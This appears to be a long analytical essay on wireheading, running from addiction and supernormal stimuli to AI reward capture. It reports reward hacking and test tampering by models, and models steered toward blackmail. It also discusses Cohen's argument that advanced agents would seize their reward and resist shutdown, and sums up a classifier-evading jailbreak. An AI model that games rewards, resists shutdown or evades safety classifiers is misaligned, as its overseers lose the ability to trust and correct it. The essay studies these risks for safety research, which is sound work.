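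Drug experiments provide better evidence that people can want something without enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The wanting in this experiment was weak. The evidence for strong wanting comes from people with addictions, who may have intense urges for a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much. Similarly, *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* found that alcohol cues spurred drinking even after experimenters spoiled its taste with quinine.

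Robinson and Berridge's theory is that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years, while their liking for the drug stays the same or falls. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, but acknowledge that some researchers think opioids work differently. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it explains little about what normally holds motivation back.

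*Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* concludes that the rewarding effect of brain stimulation does not have to pass through dopamine neurons, so dopamine is not the single output of the brain's reward system.

### Current, chemistry and giant eggs

An electric current can produce an extreme response without resembling anything an animal would normally sense. Olds used a plain 60-cycle alternating current, which only had to reach the right cells, although getting it there required surgery.

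A drug needs less access to the brain than an implanted electrode does, because it can get there through the bloodstream, but it has to fit the brain's chemistry. Cocaine, for example, blocks the molecules that clear dopamine away after its release. A random chemical would be very unlikely to do this.

Some stimuli act only through the animal's ordinary senses. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Biologists call such objects *supernormal stimuli* because they provoke a stronger response than the natural object does.

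The chick likely responds to a few simple features, such as redness, thinness and contrast, and the rod has more of them than a real bill. This rule works well in the nest because the reddest thin object there is usually a parent's bill, and the chick's ancestors never had to distinguish bills from painted rods.

| Route | Access it needs | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Electric current | A wire inside the skull | The position of the right cells |
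| Drug | The bloodstream | The brain's chemistry |
| Supernormal stimulus | The ordinary senses | The features that the circuit detects |

The electrode and the drug interfere with how the brain produces its response, so they count as wireheading. The red rod is an adversarial input, like the cleaning robot's carpet. It affects the brain through the eyes, so the skull can't block it the way it can block a wire.

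Stimuli that act through the senses may control behavior less strongly than current applied directly to the brain. The rod changed how often chicks pecked, whereas a rat kept stimulating its hypothalamus for 26 hours. But nobody designed these experiments to be compared, and sensory stimuli can also have serious effects. A bird that abandons its eggs for a fake one could lose the whole clutch.

### Why capture isn't more common

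Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge put the share who do at 25–40% for heroin, and they report that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties. The heroin figure leaves out people who never try the drug because they foresee what it might do, just as Hibbard avoids methamphetamine. But people who do try heroin are not a random sample, so 25–40% may not be the risk for everyone else.

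Surroundings can also limit wanting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when smoking is impossible, but start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, argues that wireheading may be fairly rare. He uses the word for any faking of reward signals, including through drugs and comforting beliefs. His main argument is that simple animals don't know how to fake their rewards, while sophisticated ones understand that doing so would defeat their present goals. He calls the argument speculative and mentions hearing of AIs that did wirehead themselves.

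Olds's rats could not have designed an electrode, but once an experimenter had installed one, a rat learned to use it within a minute or two. Ignorance stops an animal from inventing such a stimulus, but not from using one that something else supplies. Tomasik allows for this, since he expects simple animals to come across drugs by accident.

The second half fits people who refuse heroin, but it fits less well after exposure, when someone may sincerely want to quit and still take the drug. Tomasik adds that faking rewards through beliefs is difficult because nobody can believe something by willpower alone. That is mostly true, though he lists wishful thinking and superstition as exceptions. But drugs don't have to work through beliefs. The cocaine users in the button experiment kept pressing even though they believed they were getting a placebo.

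Tomasik also thinks that animals need something like boredom, or they would exploit a single source of reward until they died of exhaustion. Olds's rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they could press the lever all day, but those with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not. A safeguard that works for food may not work for electrical stimulation, because the current doesn't fill the stomach.

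Tomasik's evolutionary argument is stronger. If a drug is common enough in the environment, animals that find it very rewarding will leave fewer offspring, and later generations will find it less rewarding. How fast this happens depends on how often animals encounter the drug. Suppose every animal inherits either a susceptible brain or a resistant one, and a captured animal leaves no offspring. If the drug captures one susceptible animal in ten each generation, resistant animals will grow from 1% to 50% of the population in about 44 generations. If it captures one in 10,000, the same change will take about 46,000 generations.

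An animal that responds less to a drug may also respond less to food. If that reduces its number of offspring by even 1%, selection will favour susceptible animals where the drug is rarely encountered. So selection should make animals hard to capture with stimuli that their ancestors often met, but it offers little protection against electrodes, purified drugs or painted rods, and none to a designed agent with no such ancestry.

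A friend of Tomasik's suggested that human society is drifting towards wireheading, with junk food, video games and sex with birth control satisfying drives without helping anyone survive or reproduce. This counts as capture only if the objective is to spread one's genes, and most people have never had that objective. Someone who uses contraception is usually getting what they want, unlike an addict who is trying to quit.

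## Whether spreading the objective out removes the weakness

An electrode can capture a brain even though the brain has no single evaluator. This suggests that dividing an artificial agent's objective among many parts, or making it subtler than any formula, would change only the kind of stimulus that captures the agent.

Part of the claim is almost trivially true. An agent that prefers some inputs to others must have a favourite, or several that tie. For example, there are about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and an agent that ranks them must put at least one at the top. Nothing guarantees that a top-ranked image shows anything the designers care about.

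But a highest-scoring input leads to capture only if all four premises of the capture argument hold. The table lists four ways of spreading an objective out and the premise that each weakens most.

| Design | Premise it weakens most | What a stimulus must do |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators with one combined score | 2: a stimulus is within reach | Fool enough evaluators at the same time |
| An objective learned inside a large network | 3: something finds the stimulus | Push a learned preference to an extreme |
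| Separate drives that compete | 4: nothing overrides the output | Make one drive beat the others for a long time |
| A trained policy that never scores its plans | 1: the output decides what the agent does | Set off an unwanted habit directly |

### Several evaluators with one combined score

Suppose the cleaning robot has several evaluators, and each mistakenly outputs one billion for one plan in 10,000. The failures are independent, so a plan that fools one evaluator is no more likely than any other plan to fool the next. If the planner tries a billion plans, this is how many of them, on average, will get a hugely inflated combined score:

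| Number of evaluators | Average of the scores | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 30 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 0.01 | Practically none |
| 9 | 900,000 | 0.000000001 | Practically none |

The average does worst. If one of nine evaluators outputs a billion, the average is still about 111 million, so every extra evaluator is one more way to fail. A median ignores a single false reading. The chance that at least $m$ of $n$ evaluators fail on the same plan is about

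$$\binom{n}{m}p^{m},$$

where $p$ is the chance for one evaluator. For two of three this is 3 in 100 million, which gives the 30 plans in the table. For five of nine it is so small that the planner would have to try about 800 million billion plans to meet one.

Limiting every score to between 0 and 1 partly protects the average. A worthless plan that fools one of nine evaluators then averages only 0.11. A plan with a true score of 0.95 that fools four of them averages 0.972, slightly more than a plan with a true score of 0.97 that fools none, but the owner loses only 0.02 in true score if it is chosen.

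Taking the minimum is the strictest rule against false high readings because every evaluator must read too high for the result to be too high. But a single wrong low reading is then enough to reject a good plan. If each of nine evaluators wrongly gives 0 to one good plan in 100, together they reject about 9% of good plans. This hardly matters when plenty of good plans remain, but it does matter when an evaluator always gives the wrong low reading in the same place. If one evaluator misreads glare in the bathroom, the minimum would keep the robot out of that room permanently, while the median would not be affected by that one reading.

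All these figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. Suppose the designers trained every evaluator on photographs in which a certain carpet was always clean, and one plan in ten million exploits this. The search will then find about 100 plans that fool every evaluator, whether there are three or nine and regardless of the rule that combines them. Under the median rule, going from three evaluators to nine removes the 30 plans that succeed through independent errors, but these 100 remain.

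Adding a single check that fails independently would help far more than adding more checks of the same kind. For example, an evaluator could ignore images and score the forecast weight of dust in the robot's bin. If it fails in one case in 10,000, for reasons unrelated to the carpet, and plans must also pass this check, the expected number of shared failures falls from 100 to 0.01.

The figures are also based on a planner that tries plans at random. If the planner instead improves its plans step by step, an average score rises each time it fools another evaluator, so it can fool them one at a time. A median score usually rises little until the plan has fooled a majority, which removes most of the gains along the way.

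Hiding partial progress is weaker protection than it looks, though. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* describes an attack by the UK AI Security Institute on safety classifiers, which either flag a request to a language model or let it pass. The attackers put gibberish in front of a forbidden request and scrambled some of the request's letters. Heavily scrambled requests look harmless and often pass. An evolutionary search kept the gibberish that got less scrambled versions through, until an unscrambled request passed too.

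The attackers turned a yes-or-no output into a graded one. Their method got past both the classifiers and the models' own refusals, a combination that designers had hoped would be very hard to beat. It needed thousands of flagged attempts, which a company that monitors its accounts would probably notice. But nobody monitors the plans that an agent's planner tries and discards unless the designers arrange it.

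### How often real evaluators fail together

Evaluators trained on similar material share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against groups of reward models. A group worked better than a single reward model, and better still when its members had been separately pretrained (first trained on general text) from different random starting points, rather than only fine-tuned separately. Even then, some reward hacking survived because all the members made similar mistakes.

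Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$, the panel is worth

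$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those. The panel's majority vote, which works much like a median, was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

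Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of sentences that people disagree about. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. Kohli found that established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding judges stops helping. In the simplest case, each judge's error has a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. The error in the average of $J$ judges then has variance

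$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If the shared and independent parts of each judge's error both have a standard deviation of 0.1, one judge's total error has a standard deviation of 0.141. Averaging nine judges' scores reduces this to 0.105, but no number of judges can bring it below 0.1.

Disagreement among the judges depends only on $u$, so looking for plans on which they disagree cannot catch a flaw that misleads them all equally. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal the shared part of the error, because the scores would be the same if that part were genuine quality. As with Everitt and colleagues' corrupted reward, the remedy is information from another source, such as a program that checks the answer exactly.

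In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, and judges picked the best. A perfect judge could have picked a correct answer to 44 of the questions. Choosing by the average score of five judges found a correct answer to 12, choosing by their lowest score found 13, and using only the judge that had done best beforehand found nine. No rule was reliably better than the average. The test is narrow because the language model was rarely right, but it gives an idea of how often a panel can still miss a correct answer.

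These studies mostly measure ordinary mistakes, but capture depends on extreme ones. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing extreme mistakes by using near-empty responses. Judge models from several companies wrongly approved these responses, so at least some extreme flaws are shared across companies' models.

### Value-like signals inside a language model

A large network might learn its objective from examples and have no component designed as an evaluator. A search could then have no obvious target. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether such a network still contains a signal that a stimulus could drive to an extreme.

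Xu and colleagues found a small set of neurons that predict whether a model will solve a problem. They also found neurons that track changes in its chance of success. To find these, they had the model write solutions in paragraphs and, at each paragraph break, let it finish the solution several times to estimate that chance. They then looked for neurons that tracked the change since the previous break. Some peaked when the model made unexpected progress and dipped when it made a mistake. Xu and colleagues call these dopamine neurons, by analogy with brain cells that respond to surprises in reward.

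The neurons' activity tracks how well a solution is going, and nothing in the experiments shows the model acting to maximize it. But Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine neurons to guide a search among possible next steps. In such a system, the signal determines which steps the system takes, so the search could find steps that excite the neurons without improving the solution.

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews other candidates. In one study, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to move through a maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated good outcomes from bad, both in the maze and on unrelated mathematics questions. Pushing the activity towards the bad end made the model backtrack, refuse more requests and report less confidence. The same push worked on a copy that had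 never seen the maze, so training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

In another study, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 171 emotion-related directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis among them correlated strongly (0.81) with how pleasant people rate the emotions. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and reward hacking. But strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, which is hard to explain if a single scale from bad to good controls the model's behaviour.

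Williams argues that these studies do not establish anything like pleasure or pain, because the signals could equally be judgements, preferences or part of a role the model plays. But capture doesn't require pleasure, so this objection doesn't settle whether spreading the objective out prevents it. It matters more here that the researchers barely tested whether these signals make a model seek more of whatever raises them. If they don't, a signal can be extreme and still have little effect on what the model does.

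### Images that a model prefers to a cure for cancer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes a 2026 experiment that did look for the stimulus itself. Richard Ren and colleagues optimised text and images to be as attractive as possible to particular models. They call the results *euphorics*.

The researchers first measured preferences by showing a model pairs of experiences, such as two conversations with users, and asking which made it happier. They then fitted a score to each experience so that higher-scoring ones won more of the comparisons. According to Williams, a probe of the models' internal activity predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted scores did (82.9% against 84.6%), so the preferences were not just a product of the final wording.

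According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the research, the images began as random coloured noise, and the optimisation adjusted every pixel 500 times in whichever direction raised the model's preference. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference score started near −2, passed that of the best natural image at about the 75th step, and levelled off near 4.5. People see only noise in the finished images, while the models describe kittens, pandas, gardens and rainbows.

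When the researchers mixed 30 images with 644 written descriptions of events, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. The optimisation used only choices between two options, yet the models' self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and their writing became more cheerful. Their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

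A further test gave models four unlabelled options, each leading to a different kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, or optimised to be as unattractive as possible. The models had to learn by trial which option led to which kind. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

Ren and colleagues overstate this by comparing it with addiction. Any agent with a stable favourite will keep choosing it when nothing else is at stake, just as a person may always order the same dish. A stronger test is whether the model gives something up for the image. When the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance rose, but usually by less than five percentage points and seldom by more than ten. So the model consistently chose the image in the game, but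 offering it as a reward had only a small influence on behaviour that training had already shaped.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo, interviewed in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), cautions that the models may be playing a character instead of expressing feelings of their own. This makes little difference to capture as long as the system acts on the character's choices.

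The experiment is good evidence for premise 2, because a model without a designed evaluator still had a preference that a meaningless image could push far beyond its normal range. It also shows that premise 3 was hard to satisfy. The researchers needed the model's weights and a measure of preference they had built themselves, and a model is very unlikely to encounter such an image by chance. Someone could put one on a web page for an AI agent to find, but would first have to optimise it for the model that agent runs on.

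That last condition matters because, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, an image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another. Images that fool object-recognition networks often do transfer between models, as did Zhao and colleagues' near-empty responses. A plausible explanation is that models share flaws with a common cause, such as similar training data, but not flaws in the fine detail of one network. If so, combining different models would protect well against optimised noise but poorly against broad errors that the models share.

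Even the protection against noise is limited. An image made for one model usually fails on another because nobody tried to make it work there. An attacker, or a planner, with access to every evaluator in a group could adjust one image to raise all of their scores at once, and we can't judge from the failure to transfer how hard that would be.

### Drives that compete

An agent could have separate drives that take turns instead of merging its evaluators into one score. The robot might have one drive for cleaning, one for charging its battery and one for avoiding damage, and whichever was strongest at the time would control it. A false reading in the cleaning drive would then control the robot only if it made that drive stronger than the others.

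If a robot's drives have no upper limit, one that fails high can easily control its behavior. For example, if a carpet sends the cleaning drive to one billion, the robot stays in front of it until the battery dies. If every drive instead has a maximum of 1, and charging wins ties when the battery is nearly empty, the robot leaves to charge and then returns to the carpet. If charging takes two hours and a full battery lasts six, the robot spends three-quarters of its time at the carpet. It survives, but the kitchen stays dirty because the cleaning drive is the one that failed.

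Competition between drives works better when each drive also fades once satisfied. If an hour of apparent cleaning weakens the cleaning drive regardless of its reading, the robot moves on to other things. A stimulus can then capture the robot only if it also bypasses the fading, as electric current did in some of Olds's rats.

More drives also mean more targets. If each of twelve drives has an independent 10% chance of having some reachable stimulus that sends it to an extreme, there is a 72% chance that at least one does. The drives also may not be fully separate. An agent that weighs its need to charge against dirt on the floor has to put them on a common scale, and neuroeconomists have proposed that brains use such a "common currency". A stimulus that acts on this scale could capture the agent without acting on any particular drive. Fixed priorities, such as "always charge below 5%", avoid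 the common scale, but designers can write such rules only for conflicts they foresee.

So competition may do more to limit the share of behaviour that a stimulus takes over than to prevent capture. That limit is still useful, because a robot that returns to its charger, obeys its stop button and spends part of the day cleaning gives its owner time to notice the problem with the carpet.

### A policy that never scores its plans

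In the fourth design, the finished agent has no evaluator. A trained policy, such as a chatbot that just produces its next words, chooses an action directly from the situation.

Such an agent can still go badly wrong. Suppose an accident of training makes the robot return to its charger whenever it sees a certain wallpaper. The robot will fail in any room with that wallpaper, but it won't go looking for more, so it will encounter the wallpaper only through bad luck or an attacker. Unlike the robot's policy, a planner has a signal that can fail high while it is acting. If it predicted a falsely high score three rooms away, it would head there.

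Training can still build an evaluator's errors into the policy's habits, so that the objective is captured before the agent is finished. This happened when models learned to write near-empty answers for a lenient judge. A policy can also start to evaluate plans without a separate component for it. A language model that writes out three options, compares them and picks the best is scoring plans in words. The more it searches this way, the more premise 1 applies again, and the more any flaws in its judgement matter.

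Turner's preferred agent, which uses its evaluations without searching for inputs that maximise them, lies somewhere between this design and a full planner. Its design mainly weakens premise 3, because no part of the agent searches for the false reading, although someone else still might.

### Goals mixed in with everything else

Another defence is to integrate goals closely with the rest of the agent's thinking. If the robot's idea of a clean kitchen depends on the same knowledge it uses to find its way around, a stimulus that badly distorts that idea may also ruin its ability to act. The robot would then be confused instead of competently pursuing a strange goal.

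Xu and colleagues' silencing experiment gives this some support. Switching off a few value-related neurons severely impaired the model's mathematical ability, so the signal was evidently not separate from the rest of the model's processing. The euphoric images are evidence against it, because they changed preferences a lot and barely affected ability. The two results don't contradict each other, since the experiments used different models and silencing neurons is much cruder than showing a picture. But the images are closer to the stimulus that the capture argument describes, and integration offered no visible protection against them.

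### Rewards that check each other

John David Pressman, whose agent learned to fill its output with "yes", proposes giving an agent many rewards at several time scales, so that cheating on one lowers the others.

The agent would write small programs to test each stage of a plan and the final result. Training would start with tasks whose results are easy to verify, so an agent that faked an early stage would fail the whole task and learn not to fool itself. The agent would get small, frequent rewards for passing weak checks and large, rare ones for firm evidence of success. Pressman compares the intended outcome to the way most people have learned to avoid heroin.

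For the cleaning robot, the quick check might be the camera, the daily check the weight of dust in the bin, and the weekly check the owner's inspection. A photograph over the lens fools only the camera. Suppose it earns the robot one false point an hour for 100 hours, and the owner notices the dirt half the time. The owner's penalty then has to be more than 200 points for the trick to lose points on average. Slow checks need large penalties because false rewards accumulate between checks.

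Layering also depends on the checks being independent, so three checks that all rely on the camera may be little better than one. Checks that the agent writes itself are especially prone to this problem because they are likely to share its blind spots. Zhou's model, which approved its own plausible wrong answers, had this weakness. The owner's inspection and the weight of the dust are valuable checks because the robot didn't design them.

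Pressman gives an 80% chance that general-purpose agents will avoid wireheading. Part of the reasoning is that reward hacking appears early and makes agents useless, so developers will have to solve it before they can build anything very capable. But OpenAI's o3 tampered with tests in METR's experiments and was still a useful product, which suggests that reward hacking hinders development less than Pressman hopes. The layered design remains a promising sketch, and Pressman allows that its details may be wrong.

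### Where "only" goes too far

The claim is right that none of these designs rules out a harmful stimulus, and that a panel of nine evaluators gives no more protection than one against a flaw they all share. But the word "only" is wrong, because changing the kind of stimulus needed can also change how large the danger is.

A plan that fools five of nine independent evaluators may well exist, but a planner that can't find it in any realistic search is safe from it in practice. A stimulus is also less dangerous if it takes up only part of an agent's time, or if somebody has to bring it to the agent, than if the agent seeks it out and devotes all its time to it.

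The kind of stimulus determines who can supply it, and so how designers can defend against it. A euphoric image has to be made deliberately by someone with the model's weights, so designers can keep the weights secret or change the model before an attacker has finished. Neither defence would help if a flawed evaluator overrated a common carpet, because it could encounter that carpet in any house.

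## What an agent does once the signal has captured it

A cleaning robot that finds a carpet with a perfect score might stay in front of it until the battery dies. It might also lock the door so nobody can take the carpet away. The carpet has captured the robot in both cases, but the locked door is more worrying. Which happens depends mainly on how far ahead the robot looks, whether its score can still rise, and whether anyone can interrupt it.

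### When protecting the signal pays

Suppose a false signal gives an agent a reward of 1 per step, and after each reward there is a 1% chance that someone ends the signal for good. The agent can expect a total reward of 100. If it protects the signal by cutting the chance of interruption to 0.1%, it can expect 1,000, a gain of 900.

That calculation is for an agent that cares equally about every future step. One that counts only the next $T$ steps expects

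$$\frac{1-(1-h)^{T}}{h},$$

where $h$ is the chance of interruption per step.

| Steps the agent counts | Expected total, 1% risk | Expected total, 0.1% risk | Gain from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 532 |
| No limit | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

Protection usually has drawbacks too. Suppose arranging it takes 50 steps, during which the agent goes without the signal and still runs the 1% risk at each step. The agent has a 61% chance of finishing. With no limit on its horizon, it expects about 605 steps of signal from trying and 100 from staying put, so it tries. An agent that counts only the next 100 steps expects about 30 from trying and 63 from staying put, so it stays put.

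A failed attempt may also get the agent switched off at once. If so, even the agent with no limit needs a better than 10% chance of success before it will try. Until then, it makes no attempt, just like a short-sighted agent, and its owner may not be able to tell the two apart.

The idle agent in the AIXIjs maze and Ring and Orseau's agents with the delusion box had nothing to guard against, because nobody could interfere with their false signals. A robot with an owner may have to protect its false signal, since the owner could interfere with it.

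An agent has another reason to act if its signal can still rise. A larger memory can hold a larger number, so an agent with an unlimited score could always use more hardware. Capping the signal removes that reason, but the agent can still try to make its reward more certain. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, imagines an agent with a one in a million chance of losing its maximum reward over the next million years. If building a defence against comets would cut that chance to one in ten million, the agent builds it. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no better use for its effort. A small penalty for effort would outweigh such a gain, though Cohen thinks it is unclear how to build one into an agent.

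### The argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do more than passively receive a false signal. They illustrate this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

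Two explanations fit every reward the agent has received so far. In the *distal* model, reward is the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent now has reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone who might remove the paper.

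The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the distal model.
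4. Testing the two models is possible and costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.

The first four give the agent a reason to control its reward. The last two imply that it could do so despite human resistance. Cohen expects such an agent to use all the energy it can get to secure its reward, including energy that people need for growing food. He limits this claim to agents capable of taking over the world and doesn't extend it to merely human-level AI.

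### Where the assumptions might fail

Assumption 4 depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step, tampering would earn 1, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. An agent that cares about the next million steps should run the test if it gives the proximal model even one chance in 430,000. An agent that cares about only the next five steps would give up one of them to the test, so it would need to be about 58% sure of the model. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted, or *myopic*, agent shouldn't behave as the argument predicts. But he expects many developers to want agents that plan over the long term.

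Assumption 3 probably fails for an agent that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a memory cell in a computer on a planet the agent has never observed. But the proximal model adds little complexity for an agent that already models cameras and computers in detail. Designers could try to rule out the proximal model by covering the lens during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count", but a slightly longer version would still fit, in which reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough complications of this sort would make an agent ignore the proximal model altogether.

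The dispute over assumption 1 returns to Turner's claim that reward need not be what a trained agent wants. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early what raises the score and then pursue it. He argues that an agent that earns reward extremely well across many settings must therefore be trying to earn reward.

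This shows that the agent must use the score to learn what counts as success, but not what it will do when it can raise the score without succeeding. A keen player may study the scoring closely and still have no interest in a score obtained by editing the game's memory. Cohen would say that such a player has a strong bias towards the distal model, so the disagreement is then about assumption 3. Whether training produces that bias is an empirical question that the six assumptions leave open.

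Cohen has also designed agents that deliberately break assumptions. One is a "pessimistic" agent that doesn't weigh the value of new information in the usual way, contrary to assumption 2. Another is a myopic agent, which pursues only the current session's reward and is sealed in a box with its human operator. Any threat to the seal ends the session. The box is meant to make intervention provably impossible, so that assumption 5 no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues discuss other approaches, such as imitating people and quantilising, and have concerns about those too.

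An off-switch gives only limited protection. Designers can make an agent plan as if nobody will ever press the switch, so that the agent has no reason to disable it. But the agent may already have started another program to protect the reward, and switching off the agent wouldn't stop that program. Other advanced agents may also be unreliable as guards. If they want reward too, the agent they are guarding can offer to secure theirs as well.

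In Cohen's personal judgement, there is only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced long-term agent built without these precautions would break at least one assumption, and he means that figure to be generous to optimists. The argument is most convincing for an agent that plans far ahead, keeps learning from reward and has no settled goals of its own, and much less so for the trained policies that Turner describes.

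### Whether easy wireheading is a safety valve

A more hopeful view is that a captured agent will stop. The AI researcher Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem" holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. If that is right, an agent that can easily reach its reward has no need to become more capable, and the flaw acts as a safeguard. Developers might build in such a safeguard deliberately by locking the reward behind a code of known difficulty. An agent clever enough to break the code would take the reward and go idle.

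On this view, modest security could be worse than none. Closing the easy routes to the reward would leave only those that require more ability, so the first agent to succeed would be more dangerous.

Cohen agreed with his interviewer on Hear This Idea that changing a line of code would be easier for an agent than taking over the world, but he said that it wouldn't be enough. An agent that sets a memory cell to its maximum can predict that people will notice and shut it down, so it would also have to stop them.

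Editing its forecast to predict certain survival wouldn't help the agent either. A planner would judge that edit by its present forecast, just as Hibbard judges methamphetamine by his present values, and the present forecast predicts that people could still reach the switch.

The valve could still work for a myopic agent, or for one that wrecks its own planning before it understands what it is doing. A fuse might also catch an agent that can break the code but can't yet resist its owner. But developers don't want an idle machine, so they would probably close the route it used and build another agent. The valve would then have to work on each new agent, and these would be harder to stop.

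### Satisfying or redirecting the wish for a score

If a model tries to get a high score that developers could provide using almost no resources, withholding it gives the model a reason to cheat. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in 2026 that developers consider satisfying such easily met preferences. The model would get nearly the maximum score as long as nobody caught it undermining its developers, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

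The effect on its incentives is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of the maximum that the developers promise, and $c$ the model's confidence that they will pay. If a successful attempt to seize control is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, the model does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below

$$c\,s.$$

With $s = 0.99$ and $c = 0.95$, the model would need a 94% chance of success before rebelling. If it expected only half the maximum from ordinary work, a 50% chance would be enough. The promise deters rebellion much less if the model doubts it, and at $c = 0.3$ the threshold falls to about 30%.

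A companion proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, would shape the model's desire for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. The *spillway motivation*, named after the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam, is a desire to score well on the current task by whatever criteria the developers state. If flawed training rewards cheating, the hope is that it will strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a wish for power. After training, the developers tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, within safe limits. The desire then no longer influences the model's choices, and its other motives take over.

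Redwood Research compares the "score" in this design to a student's pride in work that meets the teacher's criteria, which the student keeps even if the teacher records the wrong grade. The score is not a number stored on a computer, so a model with this motive would have no memory cell to overwrite or defend. Because the model cares only about the current task, it resembles the agent in the top row of the interruption table.

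The scheme requires three things of the model:

- *Satiability*: developers can fully satisfy the desire at little cost.
- *Credulity*: the model believes what developers tell it about its score.
- *Stability*: its motives don't change during use unless the developers change them.

Each of these conditions could fail. A model might really want lasting influence, which developers can't easily grant. It might suspect that the promise of maximum reward is another test. Or its motives might drift as it reflects, learns new things or meets an attacker. A model that believes such promises too readily might also believe them from an impostor.

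Satisfying an agent's desire for a high score also leaves its other desires to determine what it does. If a model mostly wants a high score but has a weaker desire for power, giving it the maximum score could leave the desire for power as its main motive. Even without a harmful desire like this, the desire for a score may have displaced the model's good motives in training, leaving it no reason to work well. A robot that gets a score of 100 whatever it does will clean the kitchen only if it also cares whether the kitchen is clean.

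Some cheating may not come from a desire. A model that has learned to make a program exit early whenever tests are hard may keep doing so after it receives full marks. Redwood Research also warns that making score-seeking acceptable could increase cheating during training, and that a model with a single goal might scheme better than one with a collection of bad habits. The researchers were still running experiments when they published the idea, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. The proposal to meet preferences that are easy to satisfy is explicitly temporary, because an agent almost certain to win a struggle for control would have little to lose by starting one.

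### Score-seeking in the Hugging Face incident

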